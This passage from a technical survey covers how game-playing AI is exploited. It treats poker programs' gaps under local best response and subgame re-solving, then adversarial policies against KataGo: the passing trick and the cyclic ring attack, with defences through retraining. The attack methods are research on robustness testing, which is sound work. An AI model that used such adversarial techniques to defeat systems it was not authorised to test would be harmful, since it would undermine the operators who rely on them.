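| Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| The program's own bet sizes | 4,743 | 4,789 | Sizes not known | Sizes not known | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Every competition program was exploitable for more than 3,180 milli-big-blinds per hand, with 97.5% confidence. That is over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Tournament results had not revealed this weakness. The top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 milli-big-blinds per hand of one another, and Act1, the least exploitable of the four in these tests, had lost to Slumbot. The top three used the same approach, and none of them was trying to exploit the others.

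Most of this loss remained when local best response made no off-tree bets. Against the 2013 Hyperborean, it won 4,743 using only bet sizes from the program's own simplified game, which is 94% of what it won with 56 sizes. Against the 2014 version, the extra sizes didn't help at all. A program doesn't have to translate bets that are already in its simplified game, and Lisý and Bowling note that recent competition programs had generally trained long enough to play that game well. They conclude that the losses came from grouping hands. Hyperborean had plenty of practice in these betting sequences, but it treated some hands as identical when it should have played them differently, and more training in the same simplified game wouldn't have fixed that.

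The program with ungrouped hands shows the opposite pattern. The researchers could compute a true best response within the program's own four-action game, and it won only 90 per hand. Local best response won 2,403 per hand when it could use 56 bet sizes. The program and its treatment of cards were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from off-tree bets and the way the program translated them. The true difference is at least this large, because 90 is exact and 2,403 is a lower bound.

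The attack needed only a few unusual bet sizes. Local best response still won 1,849 when it could bet only the minimum, all-in, or two, four or eight times the pot. A translation rule that chose at random between nearby bet sizes reduced the loss from 2,403 to 1,981.

Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, blames translation for these programs' losses in general. That explanation fits the program with ungrouped hands but not the two Hyperboreans, which lost almost as much without translation. It also doesn't fit Slumbot, which lost more when the attacker kept to common bet sizes. The evidence for Act1 is less clear. Its loss rose from 2,597 to 3,302 when the attacker used the extra sizes, but the researchers did not know exactly which sizes it had trained on.

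The split between the two causes applies only to what local best response won. A better attacker might gain much more from off-tree bets against Hyperborean, for example by using them in the first two rounds, where this attacker usually just checked or called. The two causes are also linked, because separating hands and adding bet sizes both use memory. The program with ungrouped hands took up almost two terabytes with only four actions, so designers could add bet sizes only by grouping more hands.

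These figures measure the worst case. Claudico, built the same way, lost only about 92 per hand to some of the world's best players, who could not look up its probabilities.

### Solving the hand again during play

A program can avoid translation by working out a response to the actual bet after the opponent makes it. In chess or Go, it could search from the current position alone. In poker, searching this way can go wrong because the right play depends on which hands the opponent would have played the same way up to this point.

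Rock-paper-scissors shows the problem. Suppose one player chooses secretly, and a program must then work out its reply. If it assumes the opponent picks each option a third of the time, every reply earns zero on average, so always playing rock counts as a correct solution. But an opponent who notices this can switch to paper and win every round. Claudico used this unsafe kind of solving in the last round of betting, so it had no guarantee against being exploited there, although Polk thought it played that round best.

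Safe methods limit what the opponent can gain by changing their earlier play. For each hand the opponent might hold, the program records how much the opponent could expect to win with it under the program's original strategy, known as the blueprint. It then looks for a new strategy for the remaining play that gives the opponent no more than this amount with any of those hands. The opponent then has no reason to steer the game to the point where the new strategy begins. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) states the resulting guarantee that exploitability will not rise above the blueprint's. If the blueprint was highly exploitable, the new strategy may still be too.

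DeepStack, a program from 2016, solves the game again every time it has to act and never stores a complete strategy. Schmid, one of its designers, explains that this method can handle an unexpected bet because an opponent can't earn more from any one bet than from choosing the best of all available actions. The limits DeepStack recorded on the opponent's earnings before the bet are therefore still valid after it, and the new calculation can start from the true size of the pot. However, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and Schmid acknowledges that its recorded limits may be considerably off as a result.

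Solving to the end of the hand would take too long in the early rounds, so DeepStack looks a limited distance ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the rest. To train these networks, its designers generated 10 million random situations that follow the fourth public card and one million that follow the third. They randomized how likely each player was to hold each hand, so that the data would include combinations that good players would rarely produce. The pot sizes depended more on how existing programs played, because the designers chose their distribution to resemble pots from older programs' games.

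Moravčík and colleagues proved that, if the networks' estimates are never wrong by more than ε and each solution uses T rounds of regret minimization, DeepStack's exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Two conditions separate this from a guarantee for the actual program. Training reduces the networks' average error, while the theorem needs a limit on the error in every situation. The theorem also assumes that the program considers every legal bet, and DeepStack considers only a few so that it can play at human speed.

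### Libratus and shorter searches

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) describe nested solving, in which the program solves the rest of the hand again whenever the opponent bets. They report that this handles off-tree bets significantly better than translation. Libratus used nested solving only in the second half of a hand and relied on a detailed precomputed blueprint before that.

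Libratus's strategy for the first two betting rounds still had gaps, which its designers repaired overnight during its match in January 2017. The program took bet sizes its opponents had often used in those rounds, computed responses to them and added the responses to its blueprint strategy. By looking for weaknesses, the professionals thus also helped identify which ones to repair first. Libratus beat four top specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 77. The result doesn't show how much the repairs contributed.

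*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced a way to re-solve in the early rounds with much less computation. Like DeepStack, the method looks ahead only to a certain point. It then lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand, and the program must find a response that does well against all of them. The researchers made some of these strategies by altering the blueprint, for example by multiplying its chance of folding by ten, and others by repeatedly adding an approximate best response to the program's current strategy, much as the double oracle algorithm does.

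The researchers tested the method in a shorter form of hold'em that ends after two rounds of betting, where exploitability can be computed exactly. The simplified game contained bets of half the pot and the full pot, but the opponent opened with three-quarters of the pot. They compared translating the bet, solving again, and including the bet in the simplified game from the start. With 16 strategies to choose from at the cut-off, solving again was nearly as good as including the bet from the start. It removed most of the extra exploitability, which is good evidence that the missing bet had caused it.

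Solving again did worse than translation when the program considered only one strategy for the opponent after the cut-off, the blueprint. The program was then responding to an unusual bet while assuming that the opponent would play conventionally for the rest of the hand.

The same researchers used the method to build Modicum, which needed only 700 processor-core hours to prepare its strategy and could play on a four-core computer. Using only that prepared strategy, Modicum lost by 57 per hand to Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 competition. When it also solved during play, it won by 6, with a margin of error of 5. Modicum also beat Slumbot, but neither opponent was designed to seek out gaps in a strategy, so these matches provide little evidence of how Modicum would do in the worst case.

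### Why a failed attack proves little

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016 and won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Eleven players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Brown and colleagues point out that these players did not specialize in heads-up poker, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the best earlier programs.

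Local best response also failed to beat DeepStack, losing by between 383 and 775 per hand in four settings. It lost the most when it used 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, the setting in which it had won 2,403 from the program with ungrouped hands. So DeepStack does not have the same easily exploited gap. The researchers also aimed one test at the second round of betting, where DeepStack depends most on its networks' estimates, and local best response lost by 602.

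DeepStack could still be highly exploitable in other ways. When the program with ungrouped hands played within its own four-action game, local best response lost 536 per hand to it, although a true best response would have won 90 per hand. An attacker can therefore lose heavily to a program that has a real weakness. Moravčík and colleagues accept this and say that finding DeepStack's flaws might take a more sophisticated search.

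In a stranger example, Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to play hold'em with the same four actions in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*. Local best response lost to the network by 519 chips per hand when it could use all four actions, but won by 46 when it could only fold or call. The researchers call this counter-intuitive and do not explain it. Betting too early is unlikely to be the reason, because local best response lost by even more (867 chips per hand) when it could only fold or call in the first two rounds and had all four actions after that. Without the fold-or-call test, the network would have looked safe. None of the tests included an off-tree bet, so they don't show how the network would respond to one.

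### Plays that people avoided

Human players also have gaps, and poker programs have found some of them. Limping means being the first player to enter the pot and matching the big blind instead of raising. In a popular strategy book quoted by Ganzfried, the professional Phil Gordon wrote that "Limping is for Losers". The program Claudico, whose name is Latin for "I limp", limped with close to 10% of its hands. According to analysis by its human opponents, it seems to have made money on those hands overall.

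Claudico also used bet sizes that people rarely choose. Human players mostly bet between half the pot and the full pot, while Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes bet 20,000 chips into a pot of 500. A simple game shows how such a huge bet can make sense. The pot is 1, and the first player knows whether they hold a winning or a losing hand, each with probability one half. They can bet n, and the second player, who doesn't know which hand it is, must call or fold. In equilibrium, the first player always bets with a winning hand and bluffs with a losing one just often enough to make the second player indifferent between calling and folding. The first player's average winnings are then

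½ × (1 + n/(1 + n)).

A bet the size of the pot earns 0.75, while a bet of 40 times the pot earns about 0.99.

Real poker is more complicated because a bluffer should prefer hands that make it less likely that the opponent holds a very strong one. Claudico accounted for this poorly, so its designers removed the largest bets partway through the match, but one of the professionals later told Ganzfried that those bets had been making money.

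Pluribus, a 2019 program for six-player poker, tried limping early in its self-play but gradually gave it up, in line with human convention, except in the small blind, where it had already paid half the price of a call. That exception is consistent with Claudico's play, because the small blind acts first when there are only two players. But Pluribus made far more "donk bets" than professionals do. These are bets at the start of a round by a player who ended the previous round with a call. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers developed Pluribus with Facebook, said that most players avoid donk bets as a weak move, and Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reported that professionals usually consider them a mistake.

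Pluribus beat elite professionals while donk betting often, which is evidence for the donk bet but doesn't prove it correct. As Facebook AI explained when it presented Pluribus, the program's algorithms are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a game with more than two players, and an equilibrium there would not offer the protection it does with two. These programs also had limited freedom. Claudico could discover the value of tiny and enormous bets only because its designers had put those sizes in the simplified game by hand.

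Players have since used programs to look for gaps in their own play. Polk used Supremus, a larger reimplementation of DeepStack, to prepare for a 2021 match against the professional Daniel Negreanu, and won about $1.2 million.

### Training against weak opponents

An equilibrium strategy protects a player but does not fully exploit an opponent's mistakes. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) built a program that tries to do both. It trains against strong past versions of itself, a wider selection of older ones, and a set of deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. Part of its network processes earlier hands against the current opponent, so the program can adapt during a session.

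The researchers tested the program on two very small games, three-card Kuhn poker and six-card Leduc hold'em. In Leduc, it won 1.10 big blinds per hand against the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 against twelve opponents kept out of training. When the researchers hid the record of earlier hands, these figures fell to 0.54 and 0.52. About half of the winnings therefore came from adapting to the opponent, and this worked just as well against the new opponents.

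The held-out opponents were fairly similar to those in training. The researchers describe them as new combinations or variations of the same styles, including a softer version of the player that nearly always raises. In Leduc, they all followed fixed rules, and none was trained to find AlphaExploitem's weaknesses. An opponent trained to do so could, for instance, play badly on purpose for a while, then change its style once the program had adapted.

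Murgoci and colleagues played AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium strategy to check that it had not become weak, and it came close to breaking even. This measures its average result against one careful opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock also breaks even against equilibrium play, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. Both poker games are small enough to compute an exact best response to the version of AlphaExploitem that cannot see earlier hands, which would show whether training against weak players had left it vulnerable to a stronger one.

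## Training an attacker against a fixed Go program

Local best response, the method that exposed weaknesses in the poker programs, values a hand by its chance of winning if nobody bets again. No rule that simple can value a Go position, so researchers train a second program to find a Go program's weaknesses. They call the program under attack the victim and the program trained only to beat it the adversary.

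### Freezing the victim

In self-play, a weakness can stay hidden because both sides share it. The adversary's training removes this problem by keeping the victim fixed. For the adversary, a victim that never learns is simply part of the game's rules, like the dice in backgammon. Suppose that T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the adversary plays a and the victim plays b, and that the victim chooses b with probability π(b | s). The adversary then faces a one-player game with

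T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

When the victim is fixed, ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attacker, and the attacker's optimal policy is a best response to the victim. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach in *Adversarial Policies*. They argued that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a program and then freeze it.

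The adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays each colour equally often, equilibrium play earns zero on average. An adversary that wins a fraction p of its games earns an average of 2p − 1. A 97% win rate therefore means an exploitability of at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1.

A high win rate doesn't by itself show that an attacker has found a specific weakness, because a better all-round player would also win most games. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a non-transitive result, in which the adversary beats the victim but loses to a third player that the victim beats. They also tracked how much computation the attack used, since a copy of a Go program could beat the original if it trained for longer or searched more deeply.

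### Simulated robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues first tried the method on contests between simulated robots. The victims had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for 680 million time steps or more. The adversaries trained for 20 million, less than 3% of that. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

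To find out why, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of its games. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

To beat the runner, the adversary had to find the particular unfamiliar positions that the runner handled badly. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time, even though the random blocker produced activity in the runner's network that was almost as unusual as what the adversary produced. Results varied between contests, and in a penalty shootout the random and limp players won as often as 30–50% of the time.

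Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had, but used a different tactic, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### Adding search to the attack

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker that combines learning with tree search. Before each move, the attacker explores possible continuations, using the victim's own policy to choose the victim's replies. A neural network trained on the results replaces the hand-written valuation used in local best response.

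They tested the method in games where researchers can compute the exact answer. In limit hold'em, against a player who acts at random, the method won about 90% of what a true best response wins, while local best response won 65%. They also attacked a copy of AlphaZero at Go. According to Wang and colleagues, this attack won 90% of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when AlphaZero examined 800 positions per move.

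AlphaZero's strength in that test is uncertain because it was a private copy that had never played a human or KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through indirect comparisons with other programs, and the estimates ranged from about the level of the top 300 human players to slightly better than the best. The result left open whether the same kind of attack would work on a program far stronger than any person.

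### The attack on KataGo

Wu reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) that KataGo's self-play training needed about one-fiftieth as much computation as comparable programs. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, using the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor.

A Go program's number of visits is the number of positions it examines by search before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 visits. These estimates chain together ratings from several programs, so they depend on strength being transitive, which the attack contradicts. The broad conclusion still seems safe, because an older program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and KataGo has beaten ELF OpenGo.

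The adversary uses the same general design as KataGo, with a much smaller network that needs about a fiftieth of the computation per position. It can run the victim's network on any position but can't inspect the network's weights. Training works as follows:

1. The adversary's network starts with random settings and plays against a weak version of KataGo.
2. Before each of its moves, the adversary searches possible continuations. On the victim's turns, the search draws replies from the victim's network instead of its own.
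3. Training uses only the positions where it is the adversary's turn, so the adversary learns to beat the victim and not to imitate it.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, a stronger version of the victim takes over.

On the adversary's own turns, the search next explores the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + αP(c)√(N − 1)/(1 + n(c)),

where V(c) is the average estimated result after the move, P(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives it, and α sets how much to explore. N and n(c) count how much the search has already explored from the current position and after the move. If N is 101 and P(c) is 0.2, an unexplored move gets a bonus of 2α. After nine visits the bonus is only 0.2α, so the search returns to the move only if its results look good.

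The victim's network alone predicts how the victim would reply without searching, so the adversary underestimates a victim that does search. Simulating the victim's full search would be more accurate but would multiply the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the researchers mostly accepted the error.

The adversary starts out random and has no hope of winning its early games, but it can still learn from them. Its network, like KataGo's, also predicts details such as which player will own each point of the board, and lost games can be used to train these predictions too. The researchers trained the second and stronger of their two attacks in 28 stages. The adversary first faced a tiny early KataGo network without search, then ten later networks, and finally the newest network, with its search increasing in steps from 2 visits to 131,072.

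### The Go rules behind the attacks

The board is a 19×19 grid of points. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, then removes its stones from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in one would have no liberties while the other remained open. A group that can't escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

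The game ends when both players pass in a row. In matches between people, the players then agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which omit this step. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty intersection in areas that touch only their stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for nobody. Wang and colleagues used a slight variation that removes stranded stones only if the group around them would survive even if its owner always passed. White also received 6.5 points for moving second.

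### The passing trick

The first adversary takes a corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. A person would consider those stones dead and the game won for KataGo. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, while its scattered stones prevent KataGo from scoring most of the rest.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's newest network playing without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Just before the pass that lost it the game, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by about 86.

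Some observers thought that KataGo was losing on a technicality because it had learned to pass out of politeness, as people do. Wang and colleagues answered that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. KataGo had also trained under these scoring rules more than under any other set. KataGo's author estimated that games under these rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or as much as 10–20% counting variants whose small differences don't matter here. So KataGo's training had covered the rules well, and any gap was in the positions it had trained on.

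The weakness took little skill to find, because an unfamiliar opponent could beat these Go networks without a plan. A program that placed stones at random near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the newest network, which played without search. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that chose random legal moves. In the running contest, by contrast, random opponents had almost always failed.

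A little search mostly protected KataGo from the attack. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, the adversary's win rate fell from 88% when KataGo used 8 visits to 8% when it used 16. The researchers also wrote a rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own completely safe territory. With this rule in place, the adversary lost every game.

The rule created a new weakness, though. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones, so the right move is often to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the version with the new rule had to play and lost by 25.5. The researchers discovered this when they trained an adversary that started from an early KataGo network instead of random settings, and it repeatedly set up sekis.

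### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from a random start against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It learned to capture large ring-shaped groups. On the *Game analysis* page of the project's website, Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, goes through a typical game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

- **Moves 1–9:** The adversary plays poor moves from the start. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passes 90%.
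- **From move 20:** The adversary builds a small, square group in one quarter of the board that a good player would consider dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
- **From move 74:** KataGo's stones have begun to enclose the small group. The adversary starts to surround them from outside. Over more than 100 moves, KataGo's stones join up into a ring, with the small group inside and the adversary's other stones outside.
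- **Move 189:** The adversary makes the ring impossible to save. Until then, KataGo could have rescued it with a simple move that even someone who had played for a few months might find, and would have won by a huge margin.
- **Move 298:** The game ends, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

KataGo often detects the danger only just before the capture. In another game, with 4,096 visits, it estimated its chance of winning at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on move 250. The estimate rose above 99% on move 254, fell below 1% on move 266, rose to 99% on move 268 and fell below 1% on move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move.

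Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against KataGo with and without the passing rule.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With passing rule | No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| With passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attack works as well against the original KataGo as against the version it trained on, so it doesn't depend on the passing rule. The figure for 10 million visits is less precise than the others because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 83%. KataGo also ran many searches in parallel in that test, which tends to make it slightly weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

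To see what KataGo was getting wrong, the researchers compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with a ring that was complete in one position and broken in the other. The best move and the winning side were the same in both, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. So the ring itself causes the misjudgement. This fits the idea that the network counts the same liberties more than once as it goes round the ring, although the test doesn't show how that fault arose.

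KataGo's wins against the adversary are weak evidence that it detected the danger. Pelrine examined ten of the adversary's losses. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture a ring. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but mostly with moves that would also be natural for a player tidying up a won game.

### Why search only partly helps

Search can correct the network's mistake if it goes deep enough to reach the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo had made its losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten.

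The adversary partly made up for this by setting traps that closed earlier. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came 6.4 moves before the capture when it used relatively little search, and 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million visits. The difference is statistically significant, though it comes from only 25 games in each group. The researchers also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

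### Weak players who beat the adversary

Tony Wang, a Go novice on the team, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The adversaries may have been at a disadvantage against him because they predicted his replies using KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed the outcome, since the adversaries did poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

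One of those versions was a small network from early in KataGo's training. It was far weaker than the final network but lost to the finished cyclic attack much less often. Pelrine's analysis suggests that it did not understand rings any better. It often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these moves happened to save the ring. Stronger versions had learned not to waste moves this way, which wins more games against normal opponents but gives the adversary time to finish its trap.

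### Attacks on other programs

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both running at superhuman strength. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network instead of their own.

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* described Pelrine as a strong amateur. In this attack, the player builds a small group for the program to surround, surrounds the stones encircling it, and makes sure of the capture before the program defends. The player also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game.

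Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the remaining game, the capture succeeded, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. The automatic attack's low success rate against Leela Zero is therefore weak evidence that Leela Zero is safe. The rate was probably low because the adversary had fitted its play closely to KataGo's replies, while a person could adjust to a new opponent.

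A person could not expect a long list of copied moves to work in game after game, so the attack must exploit a general misunderstanding of rings. According to *Vision transformer*, it also works on Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, which come from separate training runs. Self-play may have given all of them too few rings to learn from, or their networks may share a limitation. They all used the same general type of network as KataGo, though changing the type did not remove the weakness.

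### How many weaknesses there are

The work on KataGo revealed at least four weaknesses: early passing, seki mistakes caused by the passing rule, mistakes with ring-shaped groups, and a blunder that appeared partway through the second adversary's training. At that stage, the adversary was capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured, but KataGo played as if its own group were not running out of liberties.

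The weakness an adversary finds depends on its starting point, the victims it faces and how long it trains. So a successful attack shows that one weakness exists, but not how many others remain. Tseng and colleagues later found further attacks that beat retrained versions of KataGo.

An unsuccessful attack is even harder to interpret. The cyclic adversary trained for 545 million steps, and for nearly the first 500 million it struggled against opponents that used search. If the researchers had stopped a little earlier, they could have wrongly concluded that search made KataGo safe.

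Training the strongest cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo and less than 2% as many games. Much of that computation went to running the victim's search. A version trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. But the full training would have taken one V100 processor about six years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before, although Go players had used KataGo since 2019. After the adversary found it, Pelrine was able to copy the method from its game records.

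*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, criticises these attacks as resource-intensive and proposes MADRID, a method that requires no training and searches directly for situations in which a program plays badly. An opponent may not be able to reach such a situation in a real game. For example, Wang and colleagues built by hand a strange Go position that Black can always win with a simple strategy. KataGo, playing both sides, lost it as Black 40% of the time, but an opponent could probably never reach that position. A trained adversary starts from an empty board, so its wins show both that the program makes a mistake and that an opponent can bring it about.

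### Whether missing experience is the cause

Large rings are rare in ordinary games, but this is only weak evidence that missing experience explains the weakness, because self-play tends to remove weaknesses that come up often. If a network's design made it misjudge a common type of position, the program would keep losing games there and would learn either to judge the position correctly or to avoid it. The weaknesses left for an adversary to find would mostly be in rare positions, whatever caused them.

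Go programs also have weaknesses that are harder to blame on unusual positions. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening capture and the other keeps escaping by a single move, often right across the board. Ladders are often the first tactic beginners learn, yet programs can misjudge them even with thousands of search visits. KataGo avoids the problem only because its author added a hand-written ladder calculation to the network's inputs. Self-play may still contain few ladders played to the end, since strong players can see who will win and stop early.

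For the passing trick, the adversary's accurate predictions show that even a much smaller network than KataGo's can learn to judge such positions. The evidence is less clear for the cyclic attack. The adversary learned to build and capture rings, but it may have missed some captures because it misjudged the rings too. A more direct test is to train KataGo on many examples of rings and see whether it can then handle new ones.

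## Retraining Go programs against the attacks

Wu gave KataGo practice with rings by starting some of its self-play games from positions that contained them. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the retrained program and tested two more defences, one using repeated rounds of training against new attackers and the other using a different type of neural network.

### Starting games from chosen positions

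Wu had already used extra practice to fix other gaps. Self-play games normally start from an empty board, so a program mostly reaches positions that its own habits lead to. Wu started some games from positions found elsewhere and had KataGo play both sides. As in its other games, KataGo learned which moves worked from the results, not by copying anyone's moves.

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes early networks trained this way, from a run that ended in June 2020. Depending on the network, 5–10% of the training used positions from human games and other outside sources. Some were starting positions, and others came with a hint that directed more of the search to an unexpected move that might be good. According to the release notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones in head-to-head matches, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up in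 those matches. The hope was that they would cope better with other opponents, but nobody had tested this yet.

In *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, lightvector (2021) asked players to send in blind spots from corner openings, which Wu was adding to the training about once a month. A typical blind spot is a good move to which the network gives a probability below 5%, and especially below 2%. The search takes unusually long to find the move, and KataGo's evaluation then jumps. Sometimes the real gap is a later move that KataGo also misses and that the first move depends on.

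Wu's most extreme use of the method was on a whole-board puzzle from the early 1700s, problem 120 of the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*. In it, more than a dozen connected stones are one move from capture, but the player who captures them too early loses the wider fight. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu calls normally trained programs "basically hopeless" at this problem because the formation is so rare.

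Wu therefore trained a version of KataGo on games that began from the puzzle. As Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* explains, KataGo received no information about which moves people thought best. Wu also adjusted White's bonus points to make the game even by KataGo's estimate, so a single point could decide the result. About halfway through a week of training, the program began to find promising moves that Wu had not seen in any earlier analysis.

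Lack of experience explains much of that failure, since KataGo's play improved so quickly once it practiced the position. But the practice covered only one position and its continuations, and volunteers still trained KataGo on it for many more months. Rings, by contrast, can form almost anywhere on the board and in a huge variety of shapes.

### Three definitions of robustness

A robust program performs well even in the worst case. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions:

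- **Human robustness:** nobody can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit.
- **Training-compute robustness:** it takes a lot of computation to train an adversary that beats the program.
- **Inference-compute robustness:** the program can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by computing more during play. For a Go program, this means using more visits.

A program can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, it might make a mistake that no beginner would make, but only in a position that an attacker would need years of computation to find. Training-compute robustness is also easy to overestimate. A successful attack shows that a certain amount of computation is enough, but another attack may need less.

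### Adding rings to KataGo's training

Wu wrote a set of positions by hand, based on the original cyclic attack. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions. Go players online then found other kinds of ring, which Wu added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

After two months, Wu reported in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* (originally titled *Go has been un-solved*) that KataGo's evaluations and choice of moves had already changed dramatically in many ring positions. They were still improving, although KataGo learned some kinds of ring more slowly than others. Such a large change from so few games suggests that rings had been very scarce before, and it shows that the network could learn to judge at least some of them.

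The original attacker no longer won any games. But attackers can also be retrained, and the method that takes the least compute is fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further instead of starting again. Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned their attacker against a KataGo network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues continued the fine-tuning against networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than twice as much of the ring training as the May 2023 network. The figure for the December network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

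| KataGo network | Cyclic attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before ring training | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Fine-tuned | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Fine-tuned to build larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attack on the December network to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an attacker that builds longer and larger rings, and it won most of its games against the May 2024 network. Training against one cyclic attack had not protected KataGo against a closely related one. A different attacker played each match, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't show that KataGo had become weaker. Fine-tuning also raised one attacker's win rate against a defended network from 0% to 92%, using 8%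 as much computation as the defence.

These results rule out a complete lack of rings in training as the explanation for the later losses, but too little variety among the rings could still explain them. In the Go Magic interview, Wu lists some of the ways these fights can differ: how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large the eyes are, and whether there are three or four groups instead of two. Ten features with three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers generated about 408,000 games in one week of November 2026. If 0.3% of those games started from ring positions, it would take almost a year at that rate to play each combination once.

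The program doesn't need to see every combination for ordinary groups, though. It judges unfamiliar fights well by applying what it learned from similar ones. A complete explanation therefore has to include why this works so much less well for rings.

### The gift attack

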